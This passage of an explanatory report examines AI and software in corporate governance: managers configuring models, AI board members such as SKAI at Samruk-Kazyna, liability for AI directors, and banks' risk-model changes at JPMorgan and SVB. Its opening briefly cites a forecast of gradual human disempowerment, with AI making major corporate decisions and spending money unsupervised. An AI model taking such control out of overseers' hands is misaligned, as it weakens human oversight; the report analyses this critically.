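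This is a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledged in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that decisions by individual people still guided most economic activity. They propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique, argues that this and similar accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while AI still made expensive mistakes, companies that caught them might do better than those that did not.

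Even then, the timing could favour less careful companies. A bank that limits its lending on one stretch of coast gives up profit every year and benefits only when a storm hits, by which time its rivals may have taken most of its customers. Competition can therefore discourage oversight that would pay for itself over twenty years. This claim is narrower than the one Kulveit and colleagues make, but easier to believe.

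### Managers who govern through software

Enriques and Zetzsche (2020), in *Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy*, expect software to serve whoever controls its design or selection, which in most companies means management. They were answering scholars who predicted that technology would make boards unnecessary by monitoring managers better than directors can. The "fallacy" in their title is to compare flawed human directors with perfect machines, ignoring that people make the software and sell it to other people.

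Their reasons are mostly practical. Independent directors have neither the time nor the knowledge to run a company's software. They also could not easily run only the part that monitors management, because it needs data from everyday operations. The fraud at Wells Fargo, a US bank where staff opened some 3.5 million accounts without customers' knowledge, began in retail sales, so software would have needed data from that level to catch it. The executive in charge of technology usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief, and vendors design their products to please the people who buy them.

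Enriques and Zetzsche's main example is executive pay. A company might buy an algorithm to design the chief executive's pay package, hoping to avoid the influence executives may have over consultants and board committees. But designing a good package requires detailed information about the company's prospects, and management largely controls that information. If the existing process favours executives, the algorithm will find the best package for the people who control that process, and the directors will receive it as the output of an objective method.

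Managers run a company for its owners but may prefer to run it for themselves, and software could make this old conflict of interest worse. Directors have learned to question what a chief executive chooses to show them, but Enriques and Zetzsche think they may be less suspicious of a machine's selection. Such directors could become management's "puppets" without realising it. In Financier Worldwide's *Time for boards to take control of tech governance* (2019), Enriques adds that software leaves less room for slack and human error. Managers who once depended on dozens of subordinates to present the figures favourably can now get the same result reliably by changing one setting.

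He recommends that a board committee oversee how the company selects and develops such software, and that the company disclose these arrangements to investors. He expects this oversight to be limited. Examining an AI algorithm after the fact achieved little with the methods available in 2019, so directors would have to monitor the process and the outcomes instead, and they would still know less than the managers they were supervising.

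Managers may also gain control without changing the board's software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models a chief executive who finds possible deals but can correctly assess only half of them on her own. She could ask the board about the rest, but asking suggests that she is not very able and makes her dismissal more likely. AI gives her private, nearly free advice. In the simplest version of the model, an AI that could correctly assess 60% of the deals she can't would cut the share needing the board's help from 50% to 20%.

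The board then hears less about the business. In the model, shareholders respond by choosing a board less inclined to dismiss the chief executive, so that she will keep talking to it. Her job becomes more secure, and the shareholders can pay her less. Giving the directors AI too offsets only part of the effect, unless it improves their skills considerably more than hers. Ferreira and Li's results are mathematical and cannot show how far real chief executives have stopped consulting their boards.

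### Telling the two accounts apart

If managers govern through software, its settings should change when their interests change. If control lies with the software itself, its recommendations should stay much the same when executives are replaced, but change when the company switches vendors. A researcher could look for companies that replaced their executives or switched vendors, but not both.

Override rates are less useful here, partly because they exclude proposals that subordinates never make for fear of refusal. Aghion and Tirole also suggest asking whom the decisions benefit and whose favour people in the organisation seek. Vendors seek the favour of executives, which is consistent with Enriques and Zetzsche's account, but vendors would do the same with any customer who has a budget.

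The best data come from banks, because regulators let large banks use their own risk models to help determine how much capital they must hold. Equity capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses. Raising more of it is expensive for a weak bank, so such a bank has a reason to prefer a model that produces low risk estimates.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks act on that reason. They studied large banks in the United States, Europe and Canada from 2002 to 2013, with 497 quarterly observations in the main sample. Each bank reported its "value at risk", a daily trading loss that it should exceed on only one day in a hundred. Over a quarter with 63 trading days, losses should exceed the reported figure about 0.63 times, however risky the bank is. The average was 0.54, close to what honest reporting would produce.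 But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation in the sample, it had 1.17 more such losses in the following quarter.

Weak banks may just have had bad models, especially in the financial crisis, when the average rose to 1.52. Begley and colleagues tested this using a rule that penalizes banks for too many excess losses. A bank with up to four in a year stays in a "green" zone, while a fifth moves it into a "yellow" zone, which brings closer scrutiny and usually a higher capital requirement. A bank just below the line therefore has a strong reason to report cautiously, while one just above it has less to lose because it has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the line had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below. Model quality is unlikely to change that abruptly between four and five, though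 banks with five may have had somewhat worse models.

Loans that several banks make jointly allow a more direct comparison, since the banks are all judging the same borrower. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk on these loans. Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova (2026), in *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks*, collected data on modelling choices, such as the simulation method and the amount of historical data, and found that banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. Banks with a less conservative simulation method reported lower market risk to the regulator while bearing more of it. In a well-known single case, Silicon Valley Bank changed the assumptions in one of its risk models before it failed in 2023.

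These studies are good evidence that people steer models towards convenient results, but weaker evidence that managers use models against their own boards. A bank's directors and shareholders may also want to avoid raising capital, and in these studies it is the regulator who is misled. Full support for Enriques and Zetzsche would require evidence that model settings changed with something only managers wanted, such as a bonus that depended on staying under the board's risk limit.

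Some outcomes also seem to serve nobody's purpose. Enriques and Zetzsche cite a study of job-related Facebook ads for courses in science and technology. The algorithm was meant to treat men and women alike, but reaching women cost more, so a given budget bought more views by men, whether or not any manager wanted that result. They also note that many developers trained compliance tools on emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in a 2001 fraud scandal, because the emails were publicly available. A company that buys such a tool gets warnings based on Enron's unusual habits, which neither the buyer's board nor its managers chose.

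The two accounts may also describe the same system at different times. An executive sets a threshold in 2021 to keep the list of loans for review short, and leaves in 2023. By 2026 nobody remembers the reason for the threshold, but staff have built their routines around the list, and the threshold still determines which loans they review. Management governed through the software at first, but it would be odd to say that the departed executive governs now.

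### Boards have always depended on filtered information

One reply to both accounts is that directors never had the control they have supposedly lost. Enriques and Zetzsche themselves quote the legal scholar Melvin Eisenberg, who observed that executives almost entirely control the amount, quality and structure of the information that reaches the board. A director who read a finance department summary in 1990 also did not know what it left out.

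This reply is largely right about the past, so filtering alone is not evidence that directors have lost control. The test is whether directors now inform themselves independently on more or fewer matters than before, which neither Spasevski and Drpljanin nor Enriques and Zetzsche measure.

Software could reduce or increase directors' control. When many people worked on a report, any of them might add a cautionary footnote or mention a worry to a director. A single system that replaces them all repeats the same omission every month. However, a company can record everything its software discarded and rerun last year's loans with a different threshold, which it could not do from a finance director's memory. This helps only if someone asks for the rerun, and directors have little reason to ask because Delaware law protects them when they rely in good faith on an officer's report.

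Directors can also find sources of information that neither the software nor management controls. Spasevski and Drpljanin argue that employees are unusually well placed to notice excessive risk-taking, and they criticise lawmakers for welcoming software into corporate governance while keeping workers out. At the hotel bank, a loan officer who drove along the coast every week would have known where the hotels stood. If such people told the board enough that it independently understood 40% of matters instead of 20%, the system's proposals would settle 54% of matters instead of 72%.

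## The case for giving AI a larger share of board decisions

The hotel bank's directors would have had more control if they had understood more of its business themselves. Supporters of AI in the boardroom think software can help directors do this, and some would also let it take part in decisions. They argue that part-time directors are short of time, rely on the managers they supervise for information, and are often less independent than they look.

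### Time, information and independence

The strongest part of the argument is that directors are short of time. A language model can process in minutes a board pack that a director has no time to study. *A Revolution in Governance*, an article in INSEAD Knowledge, published by the French business school, adds that papers often arrive just before a meeting, in language meant for expert executives. Directors may then be too unsure to act, or may act in haste. The article predicts that AI will let directors match executives' understanding of the business, and that boards will work continuously instead of in occasional meetings.

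AI could also give directors information that management did not select. *The rise of AI board members* (Bana and Julka, 2026) suggests that directors use it to compare management's reports with public disclosures, industry benchmarks and old board papers, looking for patterns and inconsistencies. At the hotel bank, a system with access to the loan files could have mapped every hotel. Someone would still have had to grant that access, which is a manager's decision at most companies.

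It is harder for AI to make a board independent of management. A human director may be a friend of the chief executive or may want to keep the fees, and software has neither problem. But one board chair asked INSEAD's researchers how AI could make a board independent if the AI learned only from management's data. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*, based on conversations with more than 50 senior directors in 2024, describes a board that approved a safety plan using surveys that covered the company's own employees but not its contractors. Incidents fell among employees and rose at the contractors' sites. A better model would not have helped, because it would still have lacked data from the contractors.

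Chief executives' enthusiasm for AI directors is another reason for caution. *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, an article by researchers at INSEAD and the Wharton School, reports that 94% of 500 chief executives polled thought AI could give better counsel than at least one of their directors. In *Bots in the boardroom*, Birchall (2026) reports that one chief executive told a software vendor he would immediately replace a couple of his directors with AI, and that he wanted to make them nervous. A board's job includes dismissing the chief executive when necessary, so it matters a good deal who chooses the directors' replacements.

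"A larger share" can also mean either using AI to help directors study proposals or letting it make proposals or vote on them. On Aghion and Tirole's account, the first use increases directors' real authority because they understand more matters independently, while the second does not. *A Revolution in Governance* supports only AI that helps directors and rejects replacing them. *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* predicts that every board will eventually have an AI member, "perhaps one with a vote".

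### The INSEAD and Wharton experiment

The most direct evidence that AI could do a board's work comes from an experiment that researchers at INSEAD and Wharton published in November 2025. Stern (2026) interviewed the two lead researchers, Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of Wharton, and describes the experiment in *Aye, robot*. The researchers gave six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots the same business case and agenda, and kept transcripts of their two-hour meetings. The human boards then assessed themselves, and independent human experts and AI assessors rated all seven boards.

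The AI board was a simulation in which several AI agents played the directors and responded to one another with no person steering the discussion. The agents followed standard board procedure and shared what the researchers call a structured memory system. Such a system typically stores the board papers and earlier discussion so that each agent can use them when it responds.

The assessors used eight criteria: decision quality, how practical the decisions were to implement, collective learning, directors' participation, use of facts, fairness and inclusiveness of the process, depth of exploration, and the chair's performance. The AI board did better on almost all of them. Stern quotes the assessors on three of these criteria.

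| Criterion | Human boards | AI board |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision quality | Went round the options without settling on a strategy | Reached clear decisions, with contingencies and next steps |
| Implementation | Seldom set concrete targets | Fitted its plans to the resources available |
| Use of facts | Made little use of the papers sent in advance | Cited figures from the papers and resolved discrepancies between them |

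Neither Stern nor INSEAD's summary gives numerical scores, so it is unclear how far apart the boards were. The assessors found the AI board weak on the informal, interpersonal and cultural aspects of governance. The researchers conclude that AI boards will not replace human ones but are already useful for planning, since a company can simulate a discussion before holding it and see which objections come up.

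### What the ratings measure

The experiment measured how good a meeting looked to the people and programs that assessed it. It could not measure whether the decisions were right, because no company carried them out. A decision to lend another $240 million to hotels on one stretch of coast can be clear, with targets and next steps, and still be risky. An AI board at the hotel bank would probably have cited the $14.4 million loss estimate accurately without discussing it further. A human board that "hesitated" would have scored worse but might have lost less money.

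Several of the criteria also favour software for reasons that have little to do with judgment. Transcripts of people talking are full of half-finished sentences, and the assessors called the human discussions difficult to follow, whereas text from a language model reads smoothly whatever its merits. Equal participation is easy to arrange when a program decides which agent speaks. Companies want every director to speak because each may know something the others don't, but agents that share the same papers, and perhaps the same underlying model, have much less to add to one another. The AI assessors may also have preferred text that resembled their own, although the human experts favoured the AI board too.

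The experiment also used only one AI board and one case, and another case, or the same agents on another day, might have produced a different gap. The executives had no money or reputation at stake, which could explain why they neglected the papers. That explanation is weak, though, because the surveys of board packs found that real directors also struggle to read their papers. The experiment is fairly good evidence that people in a two-hour meeting make poor use of written facts.

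A stronger test would use past decisions with known results, such as acquisitions made several years ago, and count how often each board approved the ones that failed. The researchers would have to choose cases too recent or obscure for their outcomes to be in the AI's training data. They would also need dozens of cases, since a good decision can turn out badly.

Yakubovich told Stern that he could not see when anyone would be sure of AI acting without major or obvious mistakes, and that a single mistake can escalate fast. Rating one meeting cannot capture this risk, because later meetings may build on the error.

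### An earlier test with simulated chief executives

A 2024 experiment at Cambridge measured results, though only in a game. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) describes 344 participants running a simulated car company between February and July 2024. According to Entrepreneur, the participants included college students and senior executives at a South Asian bank, and the AI player was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is now far out of date. Players tried to raise the company's market value for as long as they could before a virtual board fired them.

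GPT-4o beat the human participants on profitability and market share, but it did badly when the game produced unpredictable shocks, and the virtual board was quicker to dismiss it. A player that does better than people in most periods can therefore still be the wrong one to leave in charge, because a board's most important decisions tend to come when something has gone wrong. One of the researchers, Hamza Mudassir, also founded the firm that designed the game.

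Today's models might handle the shocks better, but newer tests do not always compare them with people. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), for example, leaves a human baseline to future work. The BCG Henderson Institute, a consulting firm's think tank, points out that executives in real companies face problems that nobody has framed for them, often with missing or inaccurate data. In a game, the designer has already decided which numbers matter, and better models do not remove that difference.

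### Li's "artificial fiduciaries"

Zhaoyi Li's *Artificial Fiduciaries*, a 2024 law review article, makes the most developed proposal for putting AI on boards. Heminway (2026) explains and assesses it in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*. Li would let AI agents serve as independent directors, meaning directors from outside management, but only as a minority of the board. She places them "between a human fiduciary and a tool". Companies would train them on records of past decisions. Li builds on a 2014 proposal by the legal scholars Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson that companies hire firms to provide board services instead of electing individuals.

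Li hopes that AI directors would reduce the conflict of interest between managers and owners, be more reliably independent, and make the quality of boards more consistent. Bana and Julka note that most jurisdictions, including Delaware, require directors to be natural persons, so the law would have to change first. Li would drop that requirement but set a minimum number of human directors. She would also add rules on AI directors' voting rights, terms and contract renewals, and give shareholders a statutory right to sue an AI director.

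Li also has to explain how a director's duties could apply to software. For the duty of care, she would judge the software by the quality and range of its training data, the care taken by those who enter the data, and whether the output meets existing legal standards. For the duty of loyalty, she requires that the coders and the people who hire them be impartial. The proposal is weakest on loyalty. If management chooses the software, as Enriques and Zetzsche expect, a vendor that wants its contract renewed has much the same reason to please the chief executive as a human director who wants to be renominated. Li's rules on terms and renewals could help, provided someone other than management applies them.

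Keeping AI in the minority also protects human control less than it seems to. Suppose a board has six people and three AI directors, and a proposal needs a majority of five votes to pass. The three AI directors and two people can then outvote the other four people. If the three AI directors run on the same model, they will probably vote together most of the time, which no three human directors reliably do. Li considers the related worry that human directors will give an AI colleague's view too much weight. She also considers the objections that AI may be biased, opaque, only apparently objective, expensive, and without human emotion or moral judgment. She proposes technologies and board procedures that might reduce each problem.

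The article does not persuade Heminway to suggest an AI director to the boards she advises or sits on, because too many questions remain open. But she also asks how different Li's idea is from current practice, since directors already rely on public AI tools that nobody has customised for board work. Unlike a chatbot on a director's phone, an AI director would at least have a known supplier and be recorded in the minutes.

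### VITAL and Aiden Insight

A few companies have given AI a role in board decisions without waiting for the law. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong venture capital firm, announced that it had given a board seat to VITAL, an algorithm for assessing biotechnology investments. Bana and Julka write that VITAL evaluated more than 50 risk parameters, helped the firm avoid financial collapse and earned a vote on investments. *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* also reports the vote, but calls the algorithm "really just a faster data analyst" whose recommendations human directors weighed. Both accounts could be right, because a good warning from software can save a firm from a bad investment whether or not the software has a board seat.

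International Holding Company (IHC), a large investment company in Abu Dhabi, was more cautious. In February 2024 it appointed Aiden Insight, a system from the technology company G42, as a non-voting board observer. Aiden analyses the discussion as it happens, and the minutes record its contributions. INSEAD's researchers found that it and similar tools struggle with nuance, cannot argue for their recommendations and often avoid contentious debates, where a board most needs another view. Bana and Julka's overview of August 2026 still describes Aiden by its 2024 appointment and mentions no company decision that Aiden changed.

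### SKAI at Samruk-Kazyna

Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone furthest in giving AI a share of board decisions. In autumn 2025 the government, the fund's only shareholder, appointed SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board as an independent director with a vote. The fund has assets of $96 billion and owns much of the country's oil, mining, rail and energy industry.

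Samruk-Kazyna's launch announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes a system based on Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model. The system learned from internal and external regulations, the board's decisions since 2008 and other fund records. It runs on a closed system at Kazakhtelecom, a telecoms company the fund partly owns, so that no data leaves the country. The "independent" director therefore depends on the fund's own files and on one of its portfolio companies. It should be good at detecting when a proposal departs from precedent, but it seems much less likely to detect that the precedents were bad.

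SKAI first took part in a meeting on 17 October 2025, when the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chaired a review of the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. A finance department could have supplied the figures attributed to SKAI. Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) credits SKAI with reporting that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen 75%, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, and with forecasting that they would far exceed the year's plan.

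Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive said SKAI "voted on all the items". Nothing the fund or the government has published shows that its vote changed a result. Neither the fund's account of the first meeting nor the government's (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*) mentions a split vote. An official report of a later meeting, on the results for January to July 2026, does not mention SKAI.

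One vote could rarely matter anyway. Asia-Plus' *Kazakhstan introduces AI network as member of Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors* describes SKAI as the seventh member, so it could have broken a tie among the six people. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, the fund's own list, now has SKAI beside seven people. If all seven vote, SKAI can affect the result only when they split four to three and it sides with the three, and even then it produces a tie. The government can also dismiss any director early, so a board that defied it would not last long. (When the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange announced a new director in May 2026, it counted the board as "eight people".)

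The appointment may also be illegal. Ospanov (2025), in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors*, points out that Kazakhstan's company law allows only natural persons on a board. In reply to a group of minority shareholders, the fund cited its own special statute, under which its sole shareholder elects the directors. Ospanov answers that this provision covers who chooses the directors, not who is eligible. The law also forbids directors to delegate their functions, yet people have to upload SKAI's documents, configure its participation and sign its ballot when the board votes in writing. Ospanov advises investors to get written assurances of compensation in case someone challenges a decision. According to Birchall, the country's financial regulator has since said that the appointment breaches national law.

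SKAI nevertheless kept its seat. In June 2026, a draft listing document for Kazakhstan's national railway company described it as an additional member appointed "on a pilot basis" (in the chapter *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*). The pilot's future now depends partly on new management, because on 1 December 2026 the government replaced the fund's chief executive, who had called SKAI a "quantum leap". *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev complained of bureaucracy, corruption and ineffective boards at a meeting that day. If he meant to include the fund's own board, SKAI was trained partly on the decisions of a board he considers ineffective.

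### Who pays when the software is wrong

Joanne McEnteggart of IQ-EQ, a firm that administers board meetings, told Birchall that a bot "cannot be held personally responsible in law". It also has no money to pay damages and no reputation to lose. Even Pippa Begg, whose company Board Intelligence sells AI software to boards, called giving AI a formal vote "a dangerous leap".

One reply is that the human directors remain responsible. Under Li's proposal, they would always be the majority, and no motion could pass without at least one of their votes. Those who voted for a bad decision would owe the same duties as before. But they could point out that it had passed only with the AI directors' votes, and a judge would have to decide how much that reduces their blame.

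Under Li's right to sue an AI director, the vendor or an insurer would most likely pay, and either would want a say in how the company used the system. Delaware officials are considering another answer to who would pay, a new kind of legal entity called an artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would direct the whole company, which goes well beyond holding a board seat. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) make the case for the AIC in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. They argue in Fortune (2026) that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach".

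PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* reports that the AIC could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued. Its single member, either a person or an organisation, would have to keep it adequately funded, and would lose limited liability by underfunding it or using it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. AICs could operate only in a trial supervised by a committee that includes Delaware's secretary of state and attorney general. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, the secretary of state who would run the plan, wrote it with John Nay, who founded the firm building it. Heminway wrote in late October 2026 that efforts to establish the AIC were still under way.

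A defined target for lawsuits can pay only what it owns. If an AIC with $5 million causes a $50 million loss, its victims recover at most a tenth of it, unless a court finds that $5 million was too little for the business it was in. But human directors in Delaware rarely pay damages themselves, so a shareholder who swapped one human director for an AI would seldom lose a real prospect of compensation.

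The larger loss would be in deterrence, because the threat of a lawsuit does not motivate software to ask awkward questions before a vote, though it could still motivate the people behind the software. An AIC's member, with capital at risk, would want to know how the agent makes decisions and when it fails, and a vendor that had to pay for bad votes would test its product harder. Both would be held responsible for settings they chose themselves, whereas directors who approve a model's output often had no say in how it was set up.

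## Risk assessment: does the board see the risk or the model's account of it?

Directors' lack of say over how a model is set up matters more than usual in risk assessment, because the output is nearly all they see. A bank may own thousands of loans and securities, while its board gets a few figures that software has calculated from them. Whoever chooses the assumptions behind those figures can change the figures without the bank buying or selling anything. This happened at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 and at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in 2022, and investigators' published findings show fairly well who knew what in both cases.

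### How thousands of holdings become one figure

A bank's risk model for securities usually works in four steps. The software starts with a list of the bank's holdings. It links the value of each holding to a few market prices, such as interest rates. Someone then decides how far those prices might move and how closely they move together, usually by choosing a period of past data. Finally, the software revalues the holdings under those movements and reduces the results to one figure, which risk staff compare with a limit. Directors may learn only whether the figure is under the limit.

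The best-known figure of this kind is value at risk, the daily loss that a bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. It does not show how much the bank could lose on that day. Two portfolios can have the same value at risk even if one would lose $5 million on its worst day and the other $500 million.

Suppose the hotel bank also owns $200 million each of hotel companies' bonds and airlines' bonds. Over the past four years, each holding has had a standard deviation, or typical daily movement, of 0.5%, or $1 million. Their correlation is 0.8, so they mostly rise and fall together (1 would mean exactly in step, and 0 no connection). The standard deviation of the combined holdings is √(1² + 1² + 2 × 0.8 × 1 × 1), or $1.897 million. If daily changes follow a bell curve, losses exceed 2.33 standard deviations on one day in a hundred, so the value at risk is 2.33 × $1.897 million,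 or $4.42 million.

The board's limit is $4 million, so the bank is over it. It could sell some bonds, or it could reconsider the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Value at risk | Against the $4 million limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily movement 0.5%, correlation 0.8 (four years of data) | $4.42 million | Over |
| Daily movement 0.5%, correlation 0.2 | $3.61 million | Within |
| Daily movement 0.3%, correlation 0.8 (the last, calm year only) | $2.65 million | Within |
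| Daily movement 0.3%, correlation 0.2 | $2.17 million | Within |

The bank owns the same bonds in every row. An analyst could defend each change, since last year may be a better guide to next week than data from three years ago, and the fortunes of hotels and airlines may have become less closely linked. But with both changes, the bank could buy 80% more of both kinds of bonds and stay within the limit. A board that limits a model's output but lets others choose the assumptions has given them much of the real authority over how much risk the company takes.

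### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations traced the loss in its March 2013 report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The title refers to a trader whom others in the market called the London Whale because his positions were so large.

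According to the subcommittee, the portfolio pushed the whole bank over its value-at-risk limit of $125 million for four days that January. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive and chairman of the board, approved a temporary limit of $140 million. He was told in the request that the investment office had an improved model on the way. When that model came into use at the end of the month, the office's value at risk halved from $132 million to $66 million. The breach ended, and the traders kept adding to their positions. In May the bank returned to the old model, which put the office's average for the first quarter at $129 million instead of the $67 million the bank had announced.

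The software did mislead people, but through an ordinary mistake. JPMorgan's management task force found that staff ran the model through spreadsheets, copying data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 2% to 4%, the formula divided the change by 6 rather than 3. This halved the measured movement and so lowered the value at risk.

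People were responsible for the rest. The investment office wanted relief from a limit it was breaching, one of its own employees built the new model, and the bank's model reviewers approved it. The staff may have believed that the old model overstated the risk, but a change that halved the figure in the same month as a breach should have drawn more questions. There were other warnings too, as the office exceeded its various risk limits more than 330 times between January and April.

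Dimon sat on the board, so at least one director knew about the breach and had been told about the model. The others probably heard much less. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists the recommendations a committee of directors made after its own review. The committee wanted "more systematic reporting" to the board's Risk Policy Committee on significant model risk (the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or misused), model approvals, and how the bank responds when it exceeds important limits. The directors' committee also wanted the Risk Policy Committee to have a say in hiring and firing the chief risk officer.

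The first recommendation implies that directors had not been getting such reports regularly. Most of them are therefore hard to blame for not questioning this change, although they could have asked for the reports earlier. The committee was judging its own colleagues, so it had some reason to describe the failure as a gap in reporting. The board halved Dimon's pay for 2012, to $11.5 million, partly because of the losses, and he kept both posts.

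### Silicon Valley Bank's loyal depositors

SVB took deposits mainly from technology and life science companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It failed in March 2023, the day after customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

Banks measure interest rate risk in two main ways. Net interest income is what a bank earns on its loans and bonds minus what it pays for its funding, usually projected over the next year. Economic value of equity is a longer-term measure, the present value of what the bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. This measure depends heavily on how long depositors will stay, which the bank can't know in advance because most of them may leave at any time.

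A small example shows how much that assumption matters. A bank has assets of $20 billion and deposits of $18 billion, leaving $2 billion of equity. Its assets have a duration of 4, so they lose about 4% of their value for each percentage point that rates rise. If deposits stay when rates rise, they become more valuable to the bank because it can keep paying the old low rate, so the present value of what it owes also falls. The table covers a rise of two percentage points.

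| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of assets | Fall in value of deposits | Loss of equity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $1.6 billion | $0.36 billion | $1.24 billion (62%) |
| 3 | $1.6 billion | $1.08 billion | $0.52 billion (26%) |

If the limit is a 30% loss of equity, the bank can end a serious breach by assuming that its depositors are more loyal.

SVB did much the same. It had exceeded its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. In April 2022 the bank dealt with the breach by making "counterintuitive" assumptions about its deposits instead of reducing the risk. *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a more detailed chapter, adds that the bank based the change on a consultant's study and its own analysis. The Fed considered this support poor because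 the deposits had grown so recently and because rising rates encourage depositors to move their money. SVB had also begun removing hedges in March 2022, contracts that would have protected its income as rates rose.

At the end of August 2022, the bank's liquidity stress test, a model of whether it could pay everyone who withdrew money in a crisis, showed a shortfall of about $18 billion over 30 days. In October, management revised two of the test's assumptions. One revision cut the amount the bank needed by roughly $8 billion and the other by roughly $5 billion. The Fed could not establish what management intended.

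The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (2022) had already warned the directors, in a letter of 31 May 2022, that their oversight of risk management was inadequate and that emerging risks might go undetected as a result. The supervisors had examined, among other things, how the board held senior management accountable.

| Date | Information | Who had it |
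| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 onwards | Breaches of the limits on economic value of equity | Management and the board's Risk Committee. The Fed found no evidence that the full board knew |
| May 2022 | The supervisors' criticism of the board | The full board |
| August and September 2022 | Stress-test shortfalls of about $18 billion over 30 days and $23 billion over 90 days | Management and supervisors |
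| November 2022 | The year's loss of deposits and the danger it posed for 2023 | The full board, in management's first substantial report on the subject |

The directors had already made their largest mistake in their risk appetite statement, which sets the bank's limits. It included net interest income but not economic value of equity, and its only test of income was a gradual fall in rates of one percentage point over a year. A rise in rates, which is what happened, therefore could not show up as a breach.

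SVB's directors could also have known more than the table suggests. Bloomberg Law reported that SVB had published economic value of equity for a decade before dropping it, without explanation, from its last annual report in February 2023. A majority of a US company's directors must sign its annual report, so most of SVB's board had signed reports containing the measure, even if those reports did not mention the internal limits.

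The danger at SVB was visible without a model. By the end of 2022, the bonds that the bank planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, and the group had only about $16 billion of equity. Kupiec (2023), in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, called it "shocking" that examiners had not appreciated the effect of rising rates on these bonds. He complained that virtually all the supervisors' recommendations concerned the bank's processes for models and risk limits, and that none addressed the risks themselves. But the Fed's internal surveillance reports in 2022 and early 2023 had highlighted rising interest rate risk and SVB's concentrated deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review.

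At SVB, people changed the model and the board failed to ask about the change. Supervisors called the bank's interest rate simulations unreliable in November 2022, but the Fed mostly criticized assumptions that people chose and tests that they did not run. For example, nobody at the bank compared the model's past forecasts with actual results.

The case partly fits Enriques and Zetzsche's argument that managers govern through the software they configure. Senior managers' pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no measure of risk, so they had little reason to give up profit for a long-term limit. But the Fed found that the board also put short-run profits ahead of managing risk, so the managers had little need to mislead it.

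### Aladdin and shared models

JPMorgan and SVB changed their own models, but many investors rely on a shared one. Aladdin, which BlackRock uses itself and sells to others, records each client's investments and estimates how they would respond to changes in market prices, such as a rise in interest rates. Spasevski and Drpljanin describe a single environment that combines this risk analysis with portfolio building and day-to-day operations.

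The figure of more than $21 trillion in assets on Aladdin in 2026 is probably out of date. The Financial Times reported $21.6 trillion in 2020 for only about a third of Aladdin's clients.

Clients of one platform may all make the same mistake at the same time, even if they make different trades. Suppose ten insurers use ten separate models, each with a 10% chance of missing a particular risk. On average one insurer misses it, and if the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If the insurers share one model, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten miss the risk. In practice the difference is smaller, because separate modellers tend to use similar data and methods.

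When companies use the same risk software, a board loses a second opinion, because similar figures at other companies may reflect only the shared software. Directors would learn more from a different model's estimate, or from a check that hardly needs a model, such as what the company could sell its bonds for today.

### US rules on model risk in 2026

Regulators have mainly relied on independent challenge to address model risk. In 2011 guidance known as SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve and the OCC called on banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people who understood the model, had no stake in it and had enough influence to get it changed.

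The two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists other documents the agencies withdrew at the same time, including a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The Federal Reserve expects the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

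The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* sets no enforceable standards and states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for non-compliance. However, KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) explains that supervisors may still criticise a bank when insufficient risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a violation of law.

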